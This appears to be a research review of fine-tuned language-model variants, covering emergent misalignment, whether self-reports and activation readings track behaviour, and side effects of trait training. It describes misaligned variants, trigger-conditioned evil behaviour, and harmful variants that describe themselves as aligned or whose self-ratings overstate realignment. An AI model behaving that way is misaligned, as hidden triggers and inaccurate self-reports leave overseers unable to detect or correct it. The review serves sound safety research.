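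The measured rate also depends on the denominator, since the 54 answers are 5.9 percent of the coherent answers but 4.5 percent of all answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with another judge or threshold. It also notes that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and training set-ups, so no existing result shows which is correct.

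Superficial features of the data can also have effects that look like changes in disposition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the harmful training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again. An abrupt turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first round of training.

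### What this means for a trained variant

Researchers name a variant after the behaviour in its training data, but the name may describe only a small part of how the variant differs from its origin model. Two variants can both be "misaligned" but behave differently. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, variants trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while variants trained on bad advice were more likely to give the user harmful recommendations. Variants trained on subtly wrong answers suggested fewer crimes than those trained on obviously wrong answers.

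The same data also have very different effects on different models. Bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time in the best-known experiments but only 4.5 percent in Olmo 3.1 32B, although different judges scored the two sets of answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. When two datasets produce different amounts of misalignment, part of the difference can therefore come from how well the model learned each one.

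A model's earlier dispositions also matter. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It already gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, mostly in a few specific situations. Training it on harmless human-written data raised this rate to as much as three times its original level, but the misaligned answers were still mostly of the same types. Training it on synthetic bad advice produced broad misalignment, much as it did in the normal version. On the two larger sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the harmlessness of a variant's answers correlated at about .30 with that of the pretrained model's answers to the same questions.

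Data meant to make a model sycophantic can also train it to give wrong answers. Suppose a group trains a model on conversations in which a user makes an arithmetic mistake and the assistant agrees. Every answer in that dataset is wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that wrong mathematical answers alone can cause broad misalignment. The wrong answers could therefore make the variant both more sycophantic and more malicious. To separate their effect from that of agreeing with the user, the group could train a second variant on the same wrong answers to questions in which the user suggests no answer. Changes that appear in both variants can't be due to agreeing with the user.

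The group could also use a KL penalty to keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to the origin model's, but it would have to test the result at more than one adapter scale. In the experiments on medical advice, a weak penalty produced models that gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common interventions can hide the behaviour until a certain context triggers it. A variant that looks narrow at s = 1 may therefore not be narrow at s = 2, and researchers who use scale as a dose could mistake the newly visible misalignment for an effect of more sycophancy.

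## Do self-report, behaviour and internal readings agree across trained variants?

Internal readings usually change in the same direction as behaviour when training targets a trait. Self-reports are less predictable. Some harmful variants describe themselves as harmful, while others give harmful answers just as often and describe themselves as safe. Most of this evidence concerns misalignment, so it may not apply to sycophancy or the Big Five personality traits.

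### Internal readings and behaviour

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual way of finding a trait direction. For sycophancy, the model answers a set of questions under a system prompt that tells it to flatter, then under one that tells it not to. A judge scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which used the method to study altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer gives a direction for each layer, and the researchers used the one from layer 20 of 28.

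The method needs a model that will act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that gpt-oss-20b refused when asked for evil answers, so there were no evil answers to contrast with others.

Once researchers have a direction v, they can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along it:

shift = (h̄_variant − h̄_origin) · v / ‖v‖

Here h̄ is a model's average activation at the chosen layer. If training moves the average by 10 units at an angle of 60 degrees to v, the shift along v is 5.

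According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector b to the activations. If b = αv, where v is the trait direction, training is equivalent to steering along v, so variants with a larger shift along v should show more of the trait in their behaviour. But b will usually also have a component orthogonal to v. The shift doesn't measure this component, which can also affect behaviour, so two variants with equal shifts may still behave differently.

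Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared internal shifts along an evil direction with behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained one variant on answers to health questions, written by GPT-5 in the role of an evil assistant, and another on ordinary wrong advice. The evil answers moved the model further along the evil direction and made its behaviour more evil. The wrong advice had little effect on behaviour. Su and colleagues graph the relationship but give no correlation, and a contrast between two datasets is weak evidence of whether the shift can separate mild cases from moderate ones. To test that, researchers need variants trained on datasets in which the trait ranges from weak to strong.

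They also trained a variant that was evil only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The internal reading and the level of evil behaviour both stayed close to normal without the trigger and rose sharply with it. The reading therefore tracks what the model is doing at the time. A researcher who didn't know about the trigger would find that the two methods agreed and wrongly conclude that the variant was harmless.

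These two measurements aren't fully independent, because Su and colleagues took the activations from the model's answers. If a direction tracks malicious text, its readings will match a judge's assessment of the same text, whether or not the direction captures a disposition. Reading the activations before the model starts to answer would be a stricter test.

### Does the reading pick out the right trait?

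Campbell and Fiske's test requires both convergent and discriminant validity, and agreement on the target trait shows only the first. For discriminant validity, the shift along the evil direction must correlate more strongly with evil behaviour than with, say, sycophantic behaviour across the same variants. If the two correlations were .90 and .85, the direction would mostly measure how much training had changed the model. Su and colleagues also trained sycophantic and hallucinating variants, but they compared internal readings with behaviour only for evil.

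The results for behaviour alone are fairly good. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, by training or prompting, and had a judge score all 24 each time. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target (median ratio .27). This slightly understates the change in the other traits, because it excludes the 24 of 240 runs in which the target hardly changed. The other traits also tended to change more when the target changed more.

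The internal changes separate the traits less well. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on 24 traits and measured how each variant's activations had moved on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of variants had moved in somewhat similar directions, with cosine similarities from .09 to .84. Each change had a component along one shared axis that was about 52 percent as long as the whole change. Two variants with nothing else in common would therefore have a similarity of about .27 (.52 × .52).

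Even after Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed inside the model than random pairs. By contrast, *PERSONA* found strongly negative similarities between directions for opposing traits. It derived those directions from contrasting responses, whereas Hunter and colleagues measured the direction in which training moved the model, and the two can differ. *PERSONA* also compared traits chosen as opposites, while Hunter and colleagues included pairs they identified as opposed from behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources.

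With 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues could also nearly test Campbell and Fiske's last condition, that the pattern of correlations stays the same across methods. Of six groups of traits that rose and fell together in behaviour, only the empathy group reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. This is a fairly poor result for internal readings, though it may partly reflect the choice of origin model. A pretrained model has to learn to answer like an assistant whatever trait the researchers target, which could account for much of the shared axis.

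### Self-ratings that follow training

Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour they learned only from demonstrations. Models trained to take risks or write insecure code could later state those policies, although no training example stated them. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. It matters for validity because the training data contain no self-descriptions for the model to repeat, whereas the data in the last stage of Open Character Training do.

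Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-ratings follow their behaviour as they become misaligned and are then realigned. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the resulting models on correct answers or secure code. To measure behaviour, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and kept the most harmful one.

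The models rated themselves by choosing between two words, giving a number, using a Likert scale, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The table gives judged harmfulness first and self-rated harmfulness second, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .07 / .00 | .08 / .00 | .07 / .06 |
| Wrong trivia answers | .80 / .64 | .60 / .59 | .73 / .63 |
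| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | .18 / .00 | .52 / .26 | .60 / .17 |
| Insecure code | .41 / .59 | .56 / .24 | .21 / .27 |
| Insecure, then secure code | .17 / .08 | .32 / .31 | .23 / .31 |

Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of .79. This is much higher than the near-zero agreement between self-reports and human ratings across 25 released models, probably in part because training made these 15 models differ far more. The pattern is clearest in the full-size model trained on trivia, whose harmfulness and self-rating both rose steeply after training on wrong answers and fell again after training on correct ones.

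Much of the .79 correlation comes from the three variants trained on wrong trivia answers, which score highest on both measures. Without them, the published averages give a correlation of about .60. Among the six realigned models alone, it is about .41, but six models are too few for a reliable figure.

The results for code are weaker. The mini variant was the most harmful of the three trained on insecure code, yet it rated itself the least harmful. Training the nano variant on secure code didn't make it less harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that insecure code produced less misalignment. They also note that these variants often replied with code or something irrelevant, which makes their answers harder to score.

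Self-ratings also overstated some of the recovery. Correct trivia answers lowered the nano model's self-rating from .63 to .17, but its harmfulness only from .73 to .60. A monitor that relied on self-ratings would have judged the realignment a success.

Part of that gap may come from how the study measured behaviour. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of giving at least one in ten attempts (1 − .9¹⁰). It could therefore score high for harm when judged by its worst answers, even if it accurately describes itself as mostly harmless. A fairer comparison would use the model's average answer or ask the model how it behaves at its worst.

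Vaugrante and colleagues also asked models about their intentions, for example whether a model would prefer to avoid harm or accept it in pursuit of its goals. The models' choices correlated at .90 with harmfulness. This supports self-report more strongly than the ratings do, but the models only stated a preference between two options.

The ratings didn't separate traits well. Models also rated themselves as good or evil, helpful or unhelpful, honest or dishonest, and trusted or feared, and training on wrong trivia answers shifted all of these ratings towards the bad end. The shift was largest for unhelpful (.79) and smallest for evil (.52), which is reasonable for a model that has learned to get facts wrong. But when such a model also rates itself as feared, its ratings seem to reflect a generally negative self-description more than particular tendencies.

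### Harmful variants that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff and colleagues found a much sharper disagreement. They trained six variants of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on harmful data from one domain, and tested them on 350 questions. As in the GPT-4.1 study, they counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. They also gave each variant 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more.

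The variants trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 87 to 93 percent of the questions and chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. The variants trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively, but always chose the aligned description. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second group inverted personas. Weak misalignment can't explain the inverted group, since the security variant gave harmful answers more often than any other variant.

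In a second test, each variant was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and chose the one it would be more likely to write. The financial, sports and medical variants picked their own harmful answers 99, 93 and 88 percent of the time, but picked their own harmless answers at or below chance. The insecure-code, security and legal variants showed the opposite pattern. The insecure-code variant, for example, picked 97 percent of its harmless answers and only 14 percent of its harmful ones.

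This test may be another way of asking whether the model considers itself harmful, so the result is probably not independent confirmation. The researchers had unmodified Qwen write each alternative to be the opposite of the original, so a harmful answer always appeared beside a harmless one. A model that always picked the harmless text would seem to recognise all of its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones, even if it couldn't recognise its own writing.

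The inverted variants reported some misalignment when they rated themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), with scores from .28 to .41, compared with .04 for unmodified Qwen. These ratings are compatible with the forced choices, because a model that rates itself at .4 is still closer to the aligned end and could choose the aligned description every time. Forced choices hide such partial shifts, but ratings are more easily biased by a model's tendency to give certain numbers.

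The difference between the groups disappeared in a third form of self-report. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the variants to predict how harmful a judge would find a particular answer, all six guessed too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones. This could simply reflect a tendency to guess near the middle of the scale.

The split seems reasonably robust. In Llama 3.1 70B, variants trained on the same three advice datasets chose the misaligned description 95, 81 and 76 percent of the time. The code, security and legal variants chose the aligned one 99, 90 and 86 percent of the time. Nobody has established which property of the data causes the difference.

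A preliminary analysis of activations offers one possible explanation. In each Qwen variant, the researchers computed one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated misaligned self-ratings from aligned ones. The two directions were almost at right angles, so training could move a model along one without moving it along the other.

However, the directions were also nearly at right angles in the three variants whose self-reports matched their behaviour, so the angle can't explain why only some variants show a mismatch. The self-rating direction may also be superficial, because the researchers averaged the activations over the model's reply. When the reply is just "misaligned", the direction may represent that word more than any belief the model has about itself.

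Training in two steps provides better evidence that self-report and behaviour can change separately. Weckauff and colleagues first trained Qwen on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, then on harmful advice. Compared with training on harmful advice alone, this raised the model's self-rated misalignment but hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers.

### How the choice of variants decides the answer

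Suppose a research group wants to know whether self-report agrees with behaviour, but has only some of these Qwen variants. For simplicity, assume that the financial, sports and medical variants each give harmful answers to 90 percent of questions and choose the misaligned description in 98 percent of trials. Assume also that unmodified Qwen gives harmful answers to 5 percent of questions and never chooses the misaligned description. Weckauff and colleagues measured the other figures.

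| Models in the study | Correlation between harmful answers and choosing the misaligned description |
|---|---|
| Financial, sports, medical | Cannot be computed |
| Financial, sports, medical, unmodified Qwen | 1.00 |
| Code, security, legal | Cannot be computed |
| Code, security, legal, unmodified Qwen | Cannot be computed |
| All six variants | .26 |
| All six variants and unmodified Qwen | .41 |

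If the group tested only the first three variants, it would see high harm and high self-reported misalignment, and would probably report agreement. It would report no agreement if it tested only the other three, which combine high harm with complete denial. Neither set supports a correlation, because at least one of the measures doesn't vary. Adding the unmodified model to the first set produces a perfect correlation, but the only real comparison in it is between trained and untrained models.

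In the second case, too, the same models could support a claim of strong agreement or of none, depending on the form of the self-report. With ratings instead of choices, the code, security and legal variants would score between .28 and .41, and unmodified Qwen would score .04. The correlation with harm across those four models would then be at least .73, regardless of which variant had which rating.

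A single coefficient for "misaligned models" would hide differences between origin models, training datasets and forms of self-report. Reporting results separately for each, and testing every variant at several strengths, would be more informative. If self-ratings rose steadily as the financial adapter was scaled up, that would be much better evidence of agreement than a contrast between one harmful model and one harmless one.

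### Access to its own tendencies, or an answer in character?

A harmful variant could describe itself as harmful for either of two reasons. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, so that the tendency itself helps to cause the report. Or training may have strengthened a malicious character, and the model answers as that character would, both when it gives misaligned advice and when it describes itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the second explanation requires no access to internal states.

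The idea that models answer in character explains the coherent variants well, especially as the questions used familiar labels such as "good" and "evil". It explains the inverted variants less well. A character who hides flaws in code has a reason to claim to be trustworthy, but so does one who gives subtly dangerous medical advice, and the medical variant openly identified as misaligned. The explanation can be made to fit either result afterwards, so it doesn't predict much. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to maintain a character. If so, some mismatches may not come from a coherent character.

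Access does not easily explain two of the results. The inverted variants would have to lack access or misreport what they detect. The realigned nano model, if it had good access, should have detected that most of its harmful behaviour remained. Training on correct answers may instead have restored the way an honest assistant describes itself before it restored the way one behaves.

Better evidence for access comes from tendencies that no familiar character has. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to value light three times as much as size. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute, and their reports correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the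 training couldn't guess the weights (.10 and −.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. The trained models might still have learned a fact such as "I care mostly about light" and later retrieved it without examining how they decide.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examined the network's internals in a similar experiment, which trained adapters to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. Some models began to report those preferences accurately without any training in self-report. This took sustained fine-tuning, during which the preference representations moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information could perhaps access them. In models with accurate reports, the internal components that contributed to a decision were also more similar to those that contributed to the report.

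This is some of the best evidence that a report can depend on the process it describes. It also suggests a test of the harmful variants. If the financial variant has access to its tendencies and the insecure-code variant doesn't, giving advice and self-description should overlap more in the financial variant.

Other results fit both explanations. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter is enough to produce behavioural self-awareness and that a single steering vector can reproduce the full effect. One vector might make a model take risks and describe itself as a risk-taker, without the description depending on the risk-taking. The vectors were domain-specific, so accurate reports about one behaviour don't imply accurate reports about another. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites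 work in which self-awareness weakened when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

Research on introspection outside trained variants is also inconclusive. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* gives a success rate of about 20 percent, with no false positives in control trials. The model's access to its internal state was real but unreliable, and the experiment tested a momentary state rather than a lasting trait.

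*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. In one study, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' grammar judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

The first of those studies suggests a useful control for sycophancy research. Researchers could train a second model on transcripts of a sycophantic variant, then have both models predict how often the variant will give in to users in situations the transcripts don't cover. If the variant predicts its own behaviour no better than the second model, its self-report may still be accurate, but an outside observer could have learned as much from the transcripts.

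## What else changes when a trait is trained in?

Fine-tuning a model towards a trait almost always changes other things about it as well. These collateral changes fall into three kinds:

- General damage, such as less fluent writing, weaker instruction-following or less coherent preferences
- Movement of other traits, as when an adapter meant to make a model more extraverted also makes it more agreeable
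- Traces that affect only one method, such as a fixed answer format or a constant pattern in the activations

A model trained to flatter could show all of these. It might ignore half of a long request, become more talkative, and answer a questionnaire item with a compliment instead of a number from 1 to 5. The compliment would ruin its questionnaire score but not affect how a judge rates its conversations.

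### Damage that a knowledge test misses

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, describes tests of three groups of variants: the Open Character Training personas, the AuditBench models and models with emergent misalignment. The researchers compared each variant with its origin model on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) and XSTest (which tests whether it refuses harmless requests). They also measured how well each variant predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text.

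Their most unusual test measured preference coherence. It follows Utility Engineering, earlier work in which a model chooses between many pairs of outcomes and researchers fit a utility, μ, to each outcome to predict the choices. If a model prefers a holiday to a bicycle, the bicycle to a concert ticket, and the ticket to the holiday, no set of utilities can predict its choices well. The resulting score, μ-decisiveness, runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the most coherent.

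Almost every variant had less coherent preferences than its origin model, even where the origin model already scored low. The emergent misalignment models showed this drop at all of their several sizes, though it was smaller in weaker models, which had less coherence to lose. Most variants still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions considerably worse and predicted web text less accurately. Every variant fell well short of its origin model on at least one test, so a good MMLU score is poor evidence that a variant is otherwise normal.

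Among ordinary models, μ-decisiveness generally rises with capability, so a drop could well be a sign of damage. A simpler possible cause is that training strengthened a model's tendency to pick the first option. Its choices would then depend on the order of the options and express no consistent preference, even if nothing else had deteriorated. The drop occurred in variants with very different traits, which suggests that fine-tuning in general contributes to it. A control adapter would test this more directly, since it can have side effects of its own, as it did in *Persona Cartography*.

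Whatever the cause, incoherent choices are a problem for self-report, because a questionnaire score can't be reliable if the model answers the same question differently each time.

### Damaged, or just too obvious?

One of the worst results came from an AuditBench variant of Qwen3-14B that was trained to defer to users. Qwen3 normally reasons in a marked block before it answers. The origin model used this block correctly every time, but the variant did so only 56 percent of the time. Sometimes it opened the block with stray Russian or Chinese words, and sometimes it left out the markers. When forced to use the block, it still seemed to reason effectively.

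One of AuditBench's developers replied to the note with an explanation. The team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, because a model that reasons first is harder to train to keep a secret. For Qwen, the team had written a new chat format with no reasoning markers, so the variant had probably learned a different format. This fits with its ability to reason when forced. The developer also pointed out that AuditBench's core results came from its Llama models, and expected other reasoning variants to have fewer such failures.

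Even with this explanation, the change can be harmful. Another commenter had found that full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on answers with empty reasoning destroyed its ability to reason. Variants trained with adapters sometimes reasoned strangely and sometimes normally, apparently by chance.

A third commenter accepted that μ-decisiveness might measure something real but thought the other evidence of damage was weak. Worse prediction of web text is not clearly a fault in a chat model. MMLU scores fell noticeably only in variants such as the poetic, humorous and flattering ones, which the commenter wouldn't expect to answer exam questions well. The commenter would also expect these variants to follow precise instructions less closely, and a variant trained to be very good to refuse slightly more often. The only surprise was the drop in instruction-following in a Llama variant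 trained for goodness. The commenter thought the models weren't broken, though their quirks were too obvious for a realistic test of auditing methods.

Much of this disagreement is about which changes count as side effects. If a researcher wants a poetic model, an answer in verse is the intended result, even when the user asked for three bullet points. But that answer is useless on a questionnaire that needs a number, whether or not it counts as a side effect. A researcher who studies whether methods agree therefore has to check that each variant can still give usable answers on every test in the study.

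### Training data that resurfaces

Some variants also repeat their training material when it is irrelevant to the conversation. Many of AuditBench's synthetic documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from a fictional institute called Nexus. When Arcadia Alignment gave one variant the words "Imagine a world", it continued with a passage about the opacity of systems like PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery variant replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of adding personal praise to its analysis.

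The researchers collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen variants trained on documents, without mentioning PRISM-4 in the system prompt. They found references to PRISM-4 or Nexus in about 2,800 of them (15.2 percent). In a sample of 300 of these, 41 percent contained references unrelated to the prompt, and about half of that group also described the variant's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 6 percent of all completions contained an irrelevant reference, and about 3 percent also described the hidden behaviour.

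The problem extends beyond AuditBench. A team of independent researchers reported in the comments finding similar leaks in many public variants, including some that were supposed to show their behaviour only after a trigger. Their method has a variant continue many short pieces of text, then ranks the continuations by how much less likely they are under a reference model than under the variant. A sentence about PRISM-4 ranks high because only the variant gives it a high probability. Continuations that revealed the trained behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or top 100, and some copied training examples word for word.

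Leaks can distort self-report and behaviour in different ways. If a researcher asks the flattery variant whether AI systems praise users too much, it might repeat training material about PRISM-4, which would look like an accurate self-description. In an ordinary conversation, the same material would probably seem like a confused digression, and a judge might not count it as flattery.

### Traces in the activations

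Fine-tuning can also leave a trace that hardly shows in a model's replies. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 variants of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 20 of the variants themselves, on documents containing false facts. Other groups had trained the other 13 in earlier work, on harmful advice, on number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats, or on a word-guessing game.

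They ran each variant and its origin model on 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated the average difference:

δ̄_j = mean over texts of (h_variant,j − h_origin,j)

Minder and colleagues translated this average difference into words to see whether it contained information about the training topic, even though the texts had nothing to do with that topic. One tool, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step to an activation from an earlier point and lists the tokens that the activation makes most likely. Another, Patchscope, gave clearer results. It inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words and records what the model predicts next.

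For a Qwen variant trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most informative position, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the training topic, depending on the group of variants. Adding the difference to a variant's activations also made it write text similar to its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial variant wrote about high-growth stocks.

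The researchers then asked GPT-5 to work out what each variant had learned. It identified the general topic or behaviour for 91 percent of variants when given these results and five questions to the models, but for only 39 percent when given 50 questions without the results. The trace is therefore much easier to find in the activations than in conversation, and it could change a measurement of the activations without a corresponding change in behaviour.

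Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can predict all of them slightly better by representing cake constantly. To test this, they took the variant's activations and replaced the part along δ̄ with the origin model's:

h′ = P·h_origin + (I − P)·h_variant, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

This made the variant worse at predicting its training data in all three models tested. In two of them, it also made the variant better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect on it.

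When a variant is trained on texts about flattery, some of its shift along the flattery direction may only mean that the model is constantly representing the topic. This is a serious problem for using the shift to measure the trait. To check for it, researchers could train a second variant on documents about an assistant that never flatters anyone. If that variant's reading along the flattery direction also rises, the measure is partly detecting the topic and not the tendency to flatter.

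Only narrow training seems to leave traces this strong. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat tuning. After training on a somewhat wider domain, the traces were weaker but partly detectable. Even when they compared the finished variant with a pretrained model, so that the difference included all of the chat tuning, GPT-5 could identify the narrow topic about as well as before.

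### Checking a variant against its origin model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check for such changes before they use a variant. All eleven earlier works in their survey reported how often the variants showed the target behaviour. Only four fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none fully reported chat quality. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose four checks in addition to the target behaviour, all scaled so that 1 means indistinguishable from the origin model:

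- Knowledge: the variant's MMLU accuracy divided by the origin model's
- Chat quality: the variant's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers a language model judges, divided by the origin model's
- Reasoning naturalness: 2(1 − d), where d is the proportion of cases in which a judge correctly guesses which of the two models solved a maths problem
- Activation naturalness: 1 minus the proportion of tokens decoded from activation differences on web text that relate to the training goal

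Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the checks to 80 adapters from Pando, a suite in which Gemma 2 2B follows a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. One of the simplest rules is to say yes to any car from 2010 or earlier. Pando's developers had trained the adapters with SFT. Wang, Bau and Wallace used DPO to train a counterpart for each one, which had to follow the same rule with at least 95 percent accuracy. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the origin model's.

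| Check | Original adapters (SFT) | Retrained adapters (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Chat quality | 85.7 | 94.1 |
| Reasoning naturalness | 46.7 | 88.0 |
| Activation naturalness | 98.6 | 99.4 |

The 46.7 percent means that a judge could tell the original adapters' solutions from the origin model's about 77 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A change in style could produce this score even if every solution were correct, so it doesn't mean that the adapters lost half their ability to reason. The drop in chat quality is better evidence of damage, and as in Arcadia's tests, the knowledge test barely reflects it.

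The training format can also make it almost impossible to study a model by asking it to explain itself. Pando's original adapters had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When Wang, Bau and Wallace asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no explanation, though a researcher could still study its behaviour.

Some of the improvement may come from careful tuning rather than DPO. Wang, Bau and Wallace started with mild settings and strengthened them only if an adapter failed to learn its rule, while Pando's developers used one setting for all of them. However, 63 of the 80 rules needed no adjustment and used the same learning rate as the originals, so tuning probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

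### Do damaged variants give misleading results about tools?

Wang, Bau and Wallace also tested whether the condition of a variant affects how well interpretability tools work on it. For each adapter, they gave a language model ten car decisions and the output of one of nine tools, and had it guess the hidden rule. A second language model used that guess to predict 90 further decisions.

The logit lens worked better on less damaged variants. It tended to improve most where retraining had most improved an adapter's knowledge and chat quality. Together, changes in the four checks explained 25 percent of the variance in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. In one adapter whose rule depended mostly on the brand of car, chat quality rose from 71 to 92 percent of the origin model's. The accuracy of predictions based on the logit lens rose from .56 to .76, and brand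 names became more prominent in its output. None of the other eight tools showed a similarly robust relationship.

Among the original adapters, those with better knowledge and chat quality seemed easier to understand with nearly every tool because their rules tended to be simpler. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them does less damage. The same pattern appeared when the language model saw only the ten decisions and used no tool, although a variant's chat quality can't affect how easy it is to guess a rule from a fixed list of answers. Once Wang, Bau and Wallace controlled for the rules' complexity, the correlations largely disappeared. Comparing adapters before and after retraining avoids this problem because each pair follows the same rule.

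The logit lens gave a similar result on 19 variants of OLMo 2 1B with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Its success correlated at .76 with knowledge and .61 with chat quality. The variants come from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues), which found that how readable a variant is depends strongly on how it was trained. Training method is probably the main explanation for these correlations too, because DPO variants scored higher than SFT variants on all three measures. A second tool, which uses a language model to describe activations, showed no clear relationship with any of the checks.

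Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases on medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 trained versions, 163 met the thresholds for showing their bias often with the relevant patients and rarely with others. The researchers read these variants' activations with a relative of the logit lens. The activations tended to reveal more about the racial bias in variants with better medical knowledge (ρ = .49), but less about the gender bias in variants with better chat quality (ρ = −.40). It is therefore hard to predict how damage to a variant's other abilities will affect its readability, and such damage won't always make an interpretability tool look worse than it is.

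### What the checks leave out

These medical variants also show that training in one trait can change a related tendency. The age bias was meant to affect only young patients, and a quarter of the training examples demonstrated correct answers for other patients. Across twelve DPO settings, recommendations of aggressive treatment for young patients rose from about 30 to 63 percent on average. For other patients, they rose from about 23 to 34 percent, a third as much, so the model partly learned to prefer aggressive treatment in general.

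The researchers noticed this because they had tested other patients separately. None of their four general checks measures other traits, so a variant could score close to 1 on all of them and still have become much more agreeable or talkative. Of Arcadia's tests, only XSTest comes close to measuring another trait, and it covers just the tendency to refuse harmless requests. A study of sycophancy therefore needs its own measurements of the traits most likely to change with it, such as talkativeness and agreeableness.

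### Reducing the damage

Researchers can limit unintended changes by choosing a different training technique. The table shows how much of the origin model's medical accuracy the variants kept on average, counting only those that learned their bias well enough.

| Bias | SFT | DPO | DPO, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | .74 | .88 | .92 |
| Race | .89 | .99 | .98 |
| Gender | .79 | .96 | .97 |

DPO preserved more medical accuracy than SFT for all three biases. This may be because the preferred and rejected responses share a format, so there is less for DPO to change besides the choice between them. Nobody has tested this explanation on the medical variants. Another possible reason is that DPO's frozen reference copy discourages large changes. This seems less likely, because medical accuracy hardly changed when Wang, Bau and Wallace added a KL penalty to SFT to keep the variants close to the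 origin model. The penalty mainly helped more variants learn the bias.

The "DPO" in this comparison also includes a little SFT:

loss = DPO loss + 0.5 × (−ln probability of the preferred response)

Standard DPO only increases the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so it can make both less likely. Without the extra term, the age and race biases mostly did not appear, and 70 percent of the race variants' responses contained no usable answer. Researchers who switch to DPO without this term could damage the model more than SFT would have.

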